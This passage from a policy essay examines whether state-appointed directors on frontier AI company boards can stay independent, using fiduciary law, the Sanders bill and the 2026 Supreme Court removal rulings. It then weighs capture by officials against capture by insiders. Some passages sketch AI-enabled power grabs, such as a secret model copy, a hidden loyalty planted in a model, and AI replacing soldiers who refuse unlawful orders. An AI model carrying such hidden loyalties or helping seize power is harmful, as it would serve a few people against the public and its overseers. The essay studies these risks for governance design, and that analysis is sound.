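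| Rule | What should guide her vote | What she may do with the minister's request |
|---|---|---|
| English and Delaware law | The company's interests | Consider it only as far as it affects the company |
| Union Pacific | Not stated | Answer the ministry's questions, but no duty to obey |
| Comsat | Ordinary company law | The same as in ordinary company law |
| Defense contractors' agreements | The national interest, as she sees it | Treat it as evidence of what the nation needs |
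| OECD guidance | The company's interests and the state's published goals | Refuse it, because the state should go through open channels |
| Sanders bill | The five public goals | Follow it if she can connect it to one of the goals |

Suppose waiting would cost the firm $200 million. Releasing the model now would cause an expected $500 million of damage, mostly to hospitals and small businesses, and the firm would have to pay $50 million of it. A director who thought only of shareholders' money would vote for the release even if the minister had never called, because the firm would come out $150 million ahead. The Sanders bill would do better here because it would let her vote no and protect her from shareholders who wanted the profit.

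If the firm had to pay $250 million of the damage instead, releasing now would leave it $50 million worse off, and a loyal director would vote to wait. If she voted for the release only because the minister had told her to, she would breach her duty in England or Delaware, and the company could sue her if it could prove her motive. Under the Sanders bill, she could say that the release protected jobs, and she would probably not be liable.

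Proof would be difficult under any of these rules, because the call may have left no record. She could also say that she voted yes to keep the minister from punishing the firm, and that might be true. The law could require her to tell the board about any official's request about a pending vote and have it recorded in the minutes. The safety staff could then answer the minister's arguments before the board voted, and the prospect of disclosure might deter him from calling.

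## Can appointment and removal rules keep state appointees independent?

A state-appointed director would find it easier to refuse a minister's request if the minister could not dismiss her, cut her pay or choose her successor. Many governments protect central bankers and regulators in these ways. In June 2026, however, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Congress may not protect most senior federal officials from dismissal by the president.

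### The case for insulation

Officials who want a favor from a public appointee usually need a threat or a reward. Rules on appointment and removal take away the most effective threats, so appointees don't need unusual courage to refuse. If a minister can't dismiss a director, he has to persuade her, and she can safely ask him to put his request in writing.

A government can also gain by giving up some of its own control. During the Revolutionary War, the Continental Congress printed so much money that its currency became almost worthless. It then chartered a bank, whose directors answered only to private shareholders, to maintain a sound currency. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) recounts this history and Alexander Hamilton's later warning that even the "suspicion" of political control would damage a national bank's credit. A state-nominated director at an AI firm needs similar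 trust. Engineers are more likely to tell her about a secret copy of a model if they believe that nothing they say will reach the ruling party.

The main objection is that voters can't remove an insulated director who does the job badly. If she lets a dangerous model through, or blocks a useful one for years, the president can say it was not his decision.

### The tools and how officials get around them

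Dividing nominations among several bodies stops one official from filling every seat with allies. When Congress chartered the Second Bank of the United States in 1816, it let the president choose five of the 25 directors and private shareholders choose the other 20. The protection is weaker if one party controls all the nominating bodies. Yandex's foundation, for example, excluded employees of state companies but gave five seats to state universities.

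**Long, staggered terms** limit how many seats one president can fill. Suppose a board has seven seats, the terms end at even intervals and nobody leaves early. With 14-year terms, as at the Federal Reserve, a seat opens every two years, so a president fills two in a four-year term. With five-year terms, he fills five or six. Terms must exceed nine years to guarantee that he never fills a majority. Officials can still open seats sooner by pressing members to resign.

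**Party limits.** A cap on members from one party is meant to keep some critics of the government on the board. But a president can choose independents who agree with him, or fire the other party's members and leave their seats empty. Trump fired both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in March 2025, the dismissals at issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

A for-cause removal rule forbids an official from dismissing an appointee because of how she voted, but he can look for an old fault to use as a pretext. She therefore also needs a chance to answer the charge and a judge who can keep her in office while the dispute is decided.

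**Fixed pay.** If neither the official nor the company can change a director's salary, they can't use it to punish or reward her. But an official could still cut her staff, and without engineers or lawyers she would find it hard to inspect anything. The Federal Reserve avoids this problem by setting its own budget.

**Bars on later jobs.** A director may go easy on a firm that could hire her, so some rules bar directors from taking certain jobs after they leave. Many of these bars cover only jobs in the industry, so a minister can still offer her a promotion in government. French chief executives who did favors for local politicians seem to have wanted this kind of political goodwill. Long bars may also put off good candidates who expect to return to the AI industry.

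Quorum and supermajority rules stop a few allies of the president from acting alone. But the president can also use these rules to stop the board from acting at all, as Trump did when he dismissed so many Tennessee Valley Authority directors that the board lost its quorum.

### Independence on paper at central banks

Central banks have used most of these tools for decades. In *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries over four decades. The score covered the governor's protection from dismissal, the bank's control over monetary policy and limits on its lending to the government. They also counted how often each country changed its central bank governor.

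Stronger legal protection for central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. Turnover ranged from 0.03 governors a year in Iceland, or one change every 33 years, to 0.93 in Argentina, or one about every 13 months. Argentine law gave governors four-year terms, but by custom they offered to resign whenever the government changed, and sometimes when only the finance minister did.

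Turnover is an imperfect measure of a central bank governor's independence, because a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades. Dreher, Sturm and de Haan later studied 137 countries and found that high inflation made a governor's replacement more likely, so the link between turnover and inflation doesn't prove that political dismissals caused the inflation.

More recent evidence also shows a gap between law and practice. *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (Binder, 2021) used country analysts' reports on 118 central banks and found that about 10% faced reported political pressure in an average year, and that strong legal protection did not prevent it. In Turkey, President Erdogan dismissed three central bank governors between July 2019 and March 2021, although the law described the bank as independent. He dismissed the third, Naci Ağbal, two days after Ağbal raised interest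 rates by two percentage points.

The results for industrial countries are encouraging for supporters of insulation, since most frontier AI firms are in the United States. But political interference is easier to detect at a central bank than on a company board. Central banks announce their interest rates, and investors can react within minutes if they suspect interference. If a state-nominated director dropped her objection to a model under political pressure, the public might never find out.

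### Trump v. Slaughter

The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the law let the president dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump fired two commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without accusing them of any of these. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Trump.

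Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president. In his view, officials who help the president carry out the laws use that power, so the president must be able to dismiss them at will. Roberts relied on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on a 1926 decision about a postmaster. A 1935 decision, *Humphrey's Executor*, had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from dismissal at will on the theory that the commission mainly helped Congress and the courts. The majority overruled what remained of that decision. The modern FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues for penalties, and the majority considered all of this executive power.

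Roberts also disputed the benefits of insulating officials from the president. He argued that these officials are still subject to politics because Congress gains influence over them, and that voters know whom to blame when the president is in charge.

The background of William Humphrey, whose dismissal led to the 1935 case, supports part of this argument. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, wrote that Humphrey seemed to have won his seat on the FTC more through loyalty to the Republican Party than through expertise. Humphrey also had ties to the lumber industry, which the commission had investigated. Protection from dismissal would have kept a partisan in office. But Gorsuch also worried that the president can now control how independent agencies use the broad power Congress gave them to make rules and judge disputes.

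Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote the dissent, which Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She argued that Congress had relied on *Humphrey's Executor* for 90 years and might never have given these agencies so much power without it. She also thought party limits and fixed terms are much weaker when a president can fire anyone at will, because he could dismiss all the members from the other party or everyone except the chair. In her view, the old safeguards kept officials from using agencies to punish political enemies and do favors for allies.

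Roberts's point about blame is strongest when the public can see what the agency did. Voters can judge a president for a published FTC rule, but not for the kind of private conversation that insulation is meant to prevent, such as one with a director about a newspaper's account.

The U.S. Supreme Court left several questions open. It said that some offices Congress creates may hold no executive power, and gave the Boy Scouts and Georgetown University as examples of federally chartered bodies that are plainly not under the president. It did not decide whether Congress can still protect the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court from removal. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) adds that the decision did not settle the position of "inferior officers", who work under a more senior appointee.

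The ruling may also affect ordinary civil servants. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad" and made no exception for civil service protections, although other precedents still support them. A resident inspector at an AI firm would probably be a civil servant, so her independence may depend on whether courts uphold those protections.

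### Trump v. Cook

The same day, the Court kept for-cause protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve. Trump had tried to dismiss one of them, Lisa Cook, over Bill Pulte's accusation of mortgage fraud. He called for her resignation less than 30 minutes after Pulte posted the accusation in August 2025, and he announced her dismissal five days later.

The Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while her case continues. Roberts, again writing for the majority, said Trump should have explained the evidence, given her a deadline and let her respond, at least in writing. A social media post telling her to resign did not meet those requirements. The majority did not fully define "cause" but set a substantial threshold that depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to her duties. Courts should ask whether the accusation shows that she is unfit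 or is an excuse to find a "more congenial" replacement.

This is a much stronger protection than the words "for cause" alone suggest. But the Court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or would justify dismissing her, and Trump can try again after hearing her answer.

The majority treated the Federal Reserve differently because of its history. The founders kept the First Bank of the United States, chartered in 1791, free of presidential control, and Congress largely did the same with the Second Bank. Justice Clarence Thomas replied in dissent that those banks had no sovereign power and did not officially set monetary policy, while the Federal Reserve regulates and fines private banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the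 two decisions.

Sotomayor, who joined the majority in *Cook*, asked in her *Slaughter* dissent why the same reasoning should protect only agencies that influence monetary policy. People who want an independent AI regulator could make a similar argument. A president might rush out a popular AI model despite the damage it could do later, just as he might lower interest rates before an election despite the inflation that would follow. But the *Cook* majority relied on both the dangers of political control and a historical tradition, and the founders left no comparable tradition for AI.

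Congress probably can't keep AI oversight independent by giving it to the Federal Reserve. The U.S. Supreme Court said in a footnote that it was not approving new regulatory powers for the Fed that had little to do with monetary policy.

### The commission in the Sanders bill

U.S. Senator Sanders introduced S. 4825 eleven days before the two decisions. The bill would place a seven-member commission inside the Treasury and protect its members from removal with the same wording that the Court struck down for the FTC.

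| Tool | What the bill provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nominating bodies | The Senate majority leader supplies four lists of candidates and the Speaker of the House supplies three | One party may hold both posts and the presidency |
| Terms | Five years | The terms are not staggered |
| Party limit | No more than four commissioners from one party | Four is already a majority, and independents may be allies |
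| Removal | Only for inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance | *Slaughter* probably makes this unenforceable |
| Pay and budget | A set daily rate for outside commissioners; the fund covers the commission's costs | The chair controls most staff appointments |
| Later jobs | No work for the AI companies covered by the bill for five years | Government jobs remain open |

The lists are less of a check than they seem. For five of the seven seats, the congressional leader must consult the senior member of the minority party on a committee, but need not accept any of that member's suggestions. The bill sets no minimum length for a list, so a leader could send the president a single name. A leader could also keep a seat empty by delaying the list. The president, in turn, might treat the lists as advice, since presidents have long objected to laws that limit whom they may nominate.

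If the first seven commissioners took office together, their terms would also end together, and whoever was president then could nominate the whole commission. The bill does not let commissioners stay on until their successors arrive, so there could also be nobody to vote the fund's half of the shares in every large AI company.

### Is voting shares an executive power?

The removal clause would survive only if the commission held no executive power or the courts accepted a new exception. Its defenders could point out that the commission could not make binding rules, decide cases or fine anyone, which are the FTC powers that the U.S. Supreme Court emphasized. It would vote shares, and the other shareholders could vote against it. Hamilton defended the First Bank on similar grounds, saying its powers would "only concern the disposition of its own property".

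On the other side, the commission would be part of the Treasury, manage public property and pursue goals set by Congress. The majority in *Slaughter* wrote that an agency uses executive power when it "executes" a congressional mandate against private parties. Under the bill, the government would use a tax to force companies to issue the shares, which no ordinary shareholder can do, and the commission would then use the votes to change how those companies behave.

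The early banks don't settle the matter. They show that Congress could put public money into a company without giving the president control of it. But at the Second Bank, the directors he didn't control answered to private shareholders, and he could dismiss the five he had appointed. The commissioners would be presidential appointees with public duties, so they look more like those five.

The argument that the commission would hold executive power seems stronger, so drafters should assume that the president could dismiss its members at will. A court would probably strike down the removal clause and leave the rest of the law in force, as the Supreme Court has done before. The president would then control half the votes at the country's leading AI companies through a commission that Congress had meant to be independent. Congress could guard against this by stating that the shares lose their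 votes if a court strikes down the clause. This would reduce the risk of capture by officials but also remove the bill's main check on company executives.

### Are the commission's directors federal officers?

If the people the commission places on company boards are federal officers, the Constitution limits who may appoint them. A federal officer generally holds a continuing position created by law and has significant authority under federal law.

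A company could argue that the directors meet this description, because the bill sets public goals for them to advance and overrides their ordinary duties under state law. The government could answer that the directors would hold ordinary seats on private boards, which exist under state law, and that shareholders would elect them. Each director would have one vote on company business and no power to enforce a statute. This argument is good for a single director at one firm, but weaker when one federal body places half the directors at every large AI company and gives them all the same legal mission.

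If the directors are officers, the bill's method of appointing them has a constitutional problem. Even for inferior officers, Congress can give the power to appoint only to the president, a court or the head of a department. In 2010 the Supreme Court treated the Securities and Exchange Commission as a department because it was not part of any other. The Sanders commission would be part of the Treasury, so it might not qualify as a department.

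If the directors are not officers, the president could not dismiss them directly, but he could dismiss commissioners until the commission agreed to replace the directors. The bill gives the directors no fixed term and no protection of their own against removal, so they would be only as independent as the commissioners who chose them.

### Designs that might still work

The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned the legitimacy of general procedural rules for how agencies use their powers. Congress could therefore require five of the seven commissioners to approve any vote of the shares. Because of the party limit, at least one commissioner from outside the largest party would have to agree.

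If the rule required the votes of two-thirds of the commissioners in office, the president could fire three critics and his four remaining allies could still act. If it required five votes regardless of vacancies, the commission could not act after the firings until the president found replacements whom the Senate would confirm, although some of them could be independents friendly to him.

Supermajority rules therefore prevent takeovers better than they prevent paralysis. A president who wanted to protect a chief executive could disable the check by firing three people. In Delaware, a shareholders' meeting normally needs a majority of the votes to be present. If the commission could not vote its half, a company might be unable to hold a valid meeting, and the existing directors would stay in place. Congress could reduce this danger by setting a default, such as a vote against any merger or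 change of control that the commission has not considered.

People outside the federal executive could choose the directors instead. Federal judges can appoint some inferior officers, and a judge would have less to gain from a favor than a minister would. But appointment by a court doesn't necessarily protect an official from removal. In July 2025 federal judges in New Jersey appointed a U.S. attorney, and the administration dismissed her the same day. The law let the president remove U.S. attorneys. After *Slaughter*, it is unclear whether Congress could stop him from removing other officials whom judges choose. Judges would also have little experience selecting directors for AI firms, and some might later hear those firms' cases.

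States could nominate candidates, but the Constitution does not let them appoint federal officers. Congress would have a stronger constitutional case if it gave the shares to the states and let them vote as owners. If 50 states each held 1% of a company, an official who wanted to control the public's votes would have to win over many governors from both parties. California's agreement with OpenAI shows that a state can obtain some influence over a frontier AI firm without federal help. But 50 owners may struggle to agree quickly enough to stop a dangerous release, and a president could pressure states that depend on federal money.

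Private trustees may offer the strongest protection from dismissal. A trust could hold the public's shares under a deed that sets out how the trustees must vote, who may replace them and for what reasons. This would build on the trust that held the government's shares in AIG after the company's rescue. The trustees would have no power to make rules or fine anyone, so a president would find it harder to argue that they were using his power.

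The government would have to give up real control to make this work. In 1995 the Supreme Court held that Amtrak, the passenger railroad, was part of the government where constitutional rights were concerned, because Congress had created it for public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. A trust whose members the president kept choosing might be treated the same way. Universities, professional bodies or the trustees themselves could fill vacancies instead, but then the public would have little say over people who held half the votes at the country's most powerful companies. If the trustees became too friendly with the executives, Congress might have to pass a new law to replace them, and the president could veto it.

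## Weighing capture by officials against capture by insiders

No appointment rule fully protects a director from both officials and executives. A government that wants a check therefore has to compare the risk from insiders it would remove with the risk from officials it would add. There is a long record of officials seizing power or refusing to give it up, but almost no record of technology executives doing so.

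### How often officials seize power

The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events between 1945 and early 2026, of which 472 succeeded, 408 failed and 281 were conspiracies. The totals depend heavily on definitions. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* reports only 245 removals by coup from 1950 to 2024, using data from the political scientists Powell and Thyne. Powell and Thyne have since added the August 29, 2026 attempt in Niger. Soldiers fought in the capital for several hours against forces loyal to the military government, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026).

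Elected leaders have become a more common threat to democracy than military coups. Svolik's *Polarization versus Democracy* (2019) examined 197 cases between 1973 and 2018 in which Freedom House, which rates countries' political freedom, lowered a country's status. Military coups caused 46 of these downgrades, and elected leaders who dismantled the limits on their own power caused 88. Since the 2000s, such leaders have accounted for about four in five democratic breakdowns.

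In a self-coup, a sitting leader acts suddenly and illegally against a parliament, a court or an election. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright wrote in Asia Times that they had recorded 46 self-coups by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the previous decade. More than four in five succeeded, compared with about half of ordinary coups. In *Power Grabs from the Top*, Goldsmith (2024) verified 147 self-coups by national leaders of all kinds between 1950 and 2022.

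Most leaders move more slowly. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that scores countries on democracy, counted 64 periods of serious decline that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023. If about 90 countries were democracies in a typical year, roughly 2.4% of them began to decline each year. Democracy broke down in 41 of the 49 cases whose outcome was known, or 84%. That share would fall to 64% if democracy survived in all 15 unresolved cases.

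The latest figures are no better. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025. Of these, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those had already stopped being democracies. The United States joined the list after a one-year fall in its score that only six countries have exceeded since 2000, five after military coups and one after a self-coup. American elections remained largely unaffected. The scores rely on thousands of experts, who may judge governments they dislike more harshly. Some political scientists also think this picture is too gloomy, because the share of countries that are democracies is still close to its highest ever.

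These averages probably overstate the danger in old, rich democracies. More than half of all democracies had no decline after 1994, and Chin and Wright say self-coups typically don't happen where democracy is long established. But they count Donald Trump's attempt to overturn the 2020 election as a self-coup. It is also unclear how much a seat on a technology company's board would have helped any of these leaders, most of whom managed without one.

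### Why companies have no such record

Coup researchers define coups in a way that excludes company insiders. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by the military or "other elites within the state apparatus", so a chief executive who overthrew a government with his own robots would not appear in their data. Smaller abuses by insiders, such as using a secret copy of a model to read a competitor's files, might never become public.

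The clean record of AI firms so far is weak evidence of safety. Suppose five firms have each spent eight years at the frontier, and no insider has used one to seize power. Even if the risk had been 5% per firm per year, there would have been a 13% chance of no incident in those 40 firm-years. At 1%, it would have been 67%. The record is therefore consistent with both a small risk and a fairly large one, and it covers only models that could do much less than later ones.

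The closest historical parallel may be the chartered companies that governed territory. The English East India Company had shareholders, a board and its own army. It won control of Bengal in 1757 and the right to collect taxes there in 1765, and many of its officers grew rich. Parliament first passed a law to supervise its rule in 1773, and the company did not lose its territory until 1858, after a major rebellion.

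Parliament also tried something like a state seat on the East India Company's board. From 1784 a Board of Control, chosen by the government, supervised the company's political and military decisions and could send secret orders through a small committee of directors. In the late 1830s ministers used this route to help start a war in Afghanistan, and most of the directors had no say in it. The Board of Control made the company less independent, but it also let ministers use the company's private army.

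We can't calculate a rate from a few famous companies, and AI firms are importantly different from them. The East India Company could lawfully raise troops under its charter, and it operated months away from London by sea, so Parliament learned of abuses late. An AI firm's offices and data centers are within easy reach of the police, at least while the police are stronger than whatever the firm controls.

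### Who would notice, and who could undo it

Capture by officials often takes years to show up in democracy ratings. Viktor Orbán had governed Hungary for two terms before Freedom House downgraded the country in 2019. V-Dem added Croatia to its list of declining countries only in its 2026 report, which dates the decline from 2012. The public may know much sooner, though. Opposition parties and newspapers in Hungary and Turkey warned about their countries' leaders throughout.

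Voters may recognise undemocratic behaviour and still not stop it. In survey experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, Svolik and his collaborators asked people to choose between invented candidates. Backing an undemocratic measure cut a candidate's vote share by up to 35%, but the penalty shrank when the candidates' parties or policies were far apart, because many people would not abandon their own side to punish such a candidate.

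Even so, according to the V-Dem Institute, democracy returned after 54% of breakdowns in the last 30 years. These recoveries took about six years from the start of the decline. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no country has returned to its earlier level of democracy after a decline of more than ten years. But another group of researchers found that nearly 90% of countries that had returned to democracy since 1994 failed to keep their restored level for five years.

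Capture by insiders would probably be harder to notice than capture by officials but, if someone found it early, easier to undo. A hidden loyalty in a model might have no visible effect until the insiders used it. But once a government knew about it, police could arrest the executives, and engineers could shut down the data center. Officials who capture a firm may control the police and prosecutors who would have to investigate them. Capture by insiders would no longer be easier to undo if their AI already ran the army or could disable it.

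Officials currently have lawful force but need the models and the engineers who understand them, while insiders have the models but no lawful force. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026) found in *Coup leaders* that soldiers lead most coups and civilians only a few, so the lack of force has probably been a serious obstacle for civilians.

Force alone is not enough to seize power either. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, he had troops but not the support of his own party's leaders, and parliament overturned his order within hours. Chin and Wright find that most self-coups fail because military and party leaders defect. A president with obedient AI systems would need to persuade fewer people.

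### A break-even rule

A check is worth having if the insider harm it prevents is greater than the official harm it adds. Let *a* be the fall in the probability of insider capture and *I* the harm it would do. Let *b* be the rise in the probability of capture by officials and *O* the harm of that. The check pays if:

*a × I > b × O*

Suppose a check cuts the chance of insider capture from 4% to 2% and raises the chance of capture by officials from 1% to 2%. It removes two percentage points of one risk and adds one point of the other, so it pays unless capture by officials is more than twice as bad. If the harm from insider capture is 100, the expected harm is:

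| Harm if officials capture the firm | Expected harm without the check | Expected harm with the check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 4 |
| 200 | 6 | 6 |
| 300 | 7 | 8 |

A check also delays some safe and useful releases. If the harm from those delays were 0.5 on the same scale, the check would no longer be worthwhile once capture by officials was 1.5 times as bad as capture by insiders.

The harm from capture depends on how long it lasts. Suppose insiders would do 25 units of harm a year until the state stopped them after four years, for a total of 100. Officials with a state seat might do only 20 a year, but over 15 years that comes to 300. If an election removed them after five years, the total would be 100, the same as for insiders, and if it removed them sooner, the total would be lower. A state seat is therefore more likely to reduce harm in a country where the government can still lose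 an election.

Because the rule compares changes in risk, it can favor a check even where officials are the greater danger overall. If officials already had a 10% chance of capturing a firm through contracts and emergency powers, and a government board seat raised this to 10.5%, the same cut in insider risk would still justify the seat unless capture by officials was more than four times as bad as capture by insiders. Ranking the two dangers therefore does not settle whether a particular check is worth having.

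All these figures are invented, and small changes in them matter a lot. If a check might cut insider risk by 0.5 to 3 points and raise official risk by 0.25 to 2 points, the break-even ratio could range from 0.25 to 12. The check would do net harm in the worst case even if capture by officials was only a third as bad as capture by insiders, and net good in the best case even if it was ten times as bad.

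### When the two work together

The simple rule leaves out collusion, in which an executive and an official each supply what the other lacks. At Eskom, officials and their business allies used the same board seats. In an older case, Cecil Rhodes was prime minister of the Cape Colony and had also founded the British South Africa Company, which governed neighboring territory under a royal charter. In December 1895 about 600 men, many of them company police, invaded the Transvaal republic as part of a plot he had backed. They surrendered within days, and Rhodes had to resign as prime minister.

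Collusion between a government official and an AI firm's executive could be worse than either kind of capture alone, because together they would have both advanced models and lawful force. It would also be harder to expose, because the official would not want to investigate the executive, and the executive would not go to court or to the newspapers.

Suppose collusion between officials and insiders does 300 units of harm, while capture by either group alone does 100. A director who answers to the minister might double the chance of collusion by giving the minister a private route to the chief executive. A director who answers to an independent body might halve that chance, because the minister and the chief executive would have to hide their dealings from the director.

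| | No check | Director answers to the minister | Director answers to an independent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders alone | 4% | 2% | 2% |
| Officials alone | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Both together | 0.5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| Expected harm | 6.5 | 7 | 4.75 |

Without collusion, the check improved the outcome by 1. When collusion is possible, the minister's director worsens the outcome by 0.5, while the independent director improves it by 1.75. The minister's director stops being worthwhile once she raises the chance of collusion by more than a third of a percentage point. Nobody could estimate such a small change in advance, so it makes more sense to design the seat to guard against collusion than to argue about the exact figures.

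### How writers have ranked the dangers

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar treat both heads of state and the leaders of AI projects as serious threats. Others have considered one a greater threat than the other.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed authoritarian governments in an essay and then wrote that "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). He argued that companies control the data centers and have the most expertise, and that some could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. He also wants limits on democracies. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* says he absolutely opposes domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and fears that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". He called for guardrails "for everyone",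 according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

Critics accuse Anthropic of stirring up fear to limit competition, which is a reason to examine Amodei's motives. But a self-interested executive would hardly name firms like his own as the second-greatest danger. A better objection is that he ranks authoritarian governments as more dangerous than companies, while the dispute over government-appointed directors is mostly about elected officials and executives in the same democracy. His worry about too few people having control applies to both groups.

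The research group Forethought, which published Davidson and his co-authors' report, also published *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*. It rates the risk from government use of AI as similarly important to misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals their makers did not intend. Companies could also use AI to escape the limits that a human workforce imposes, but Forethought considers governments a unique problem because of their size and their monopoly on legitimate violence. Like Davidson, it worries that AI could replace people who refuse unlawful orders. Suppliers often can't see abuses because many contracts forbid them to keep any data.

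Forethought wants laws that would:

- require government AI systems to follow the law rather than just instructions
- limit how much autonomous force one person can command
- make agencies log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records
- send automatic warnings of suspicious AI behavior to a court or a congressional committee
- let whistleblowers in national security agencies talk to Congress

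Forethought sees an opening in the defense and intelligence bills that Congress has to pass every year. If the government ever ran its own AI project, it would want the project to have a board representing several independent interests, outside audits and an expiration date.

These rules would make government board seats safer, since an official who captured a firm would still have trouble using its models secretly. The best objection to the ranking is that the state's monopoly on force restrains insiders only while it lasts, and a company that could build its own drones or hack the army's might end it. The proposed oversight also relies heavily on Congress, and the V-Dem Institute finds that legislatures can do very little once a democracy has begun to decline. Forethought concedes that some of its rules could slow the government's adoption of AI, which would matter if a foreign rival did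 not slow down too.

**Private control of access as the nearer danger.** In April 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release. Through Project Glasswing, it gave early access to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, so they could fix weaknesses in their software before attackers had similar models. Some people who study AI-enabled coups praised this but saw two dangers. A small group with such a model would need fewer helpers to disrupt a country's systems at a decisive moment, and a private company was choosing which institutions could defend themselves, without agreed public criteria.

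The main objection is that a hacking advantage may last only months before competitors catch up, and that people who disrupt a government still need force to replace it. Anthropic's control over access was also brief, because the government issued its export order in June.
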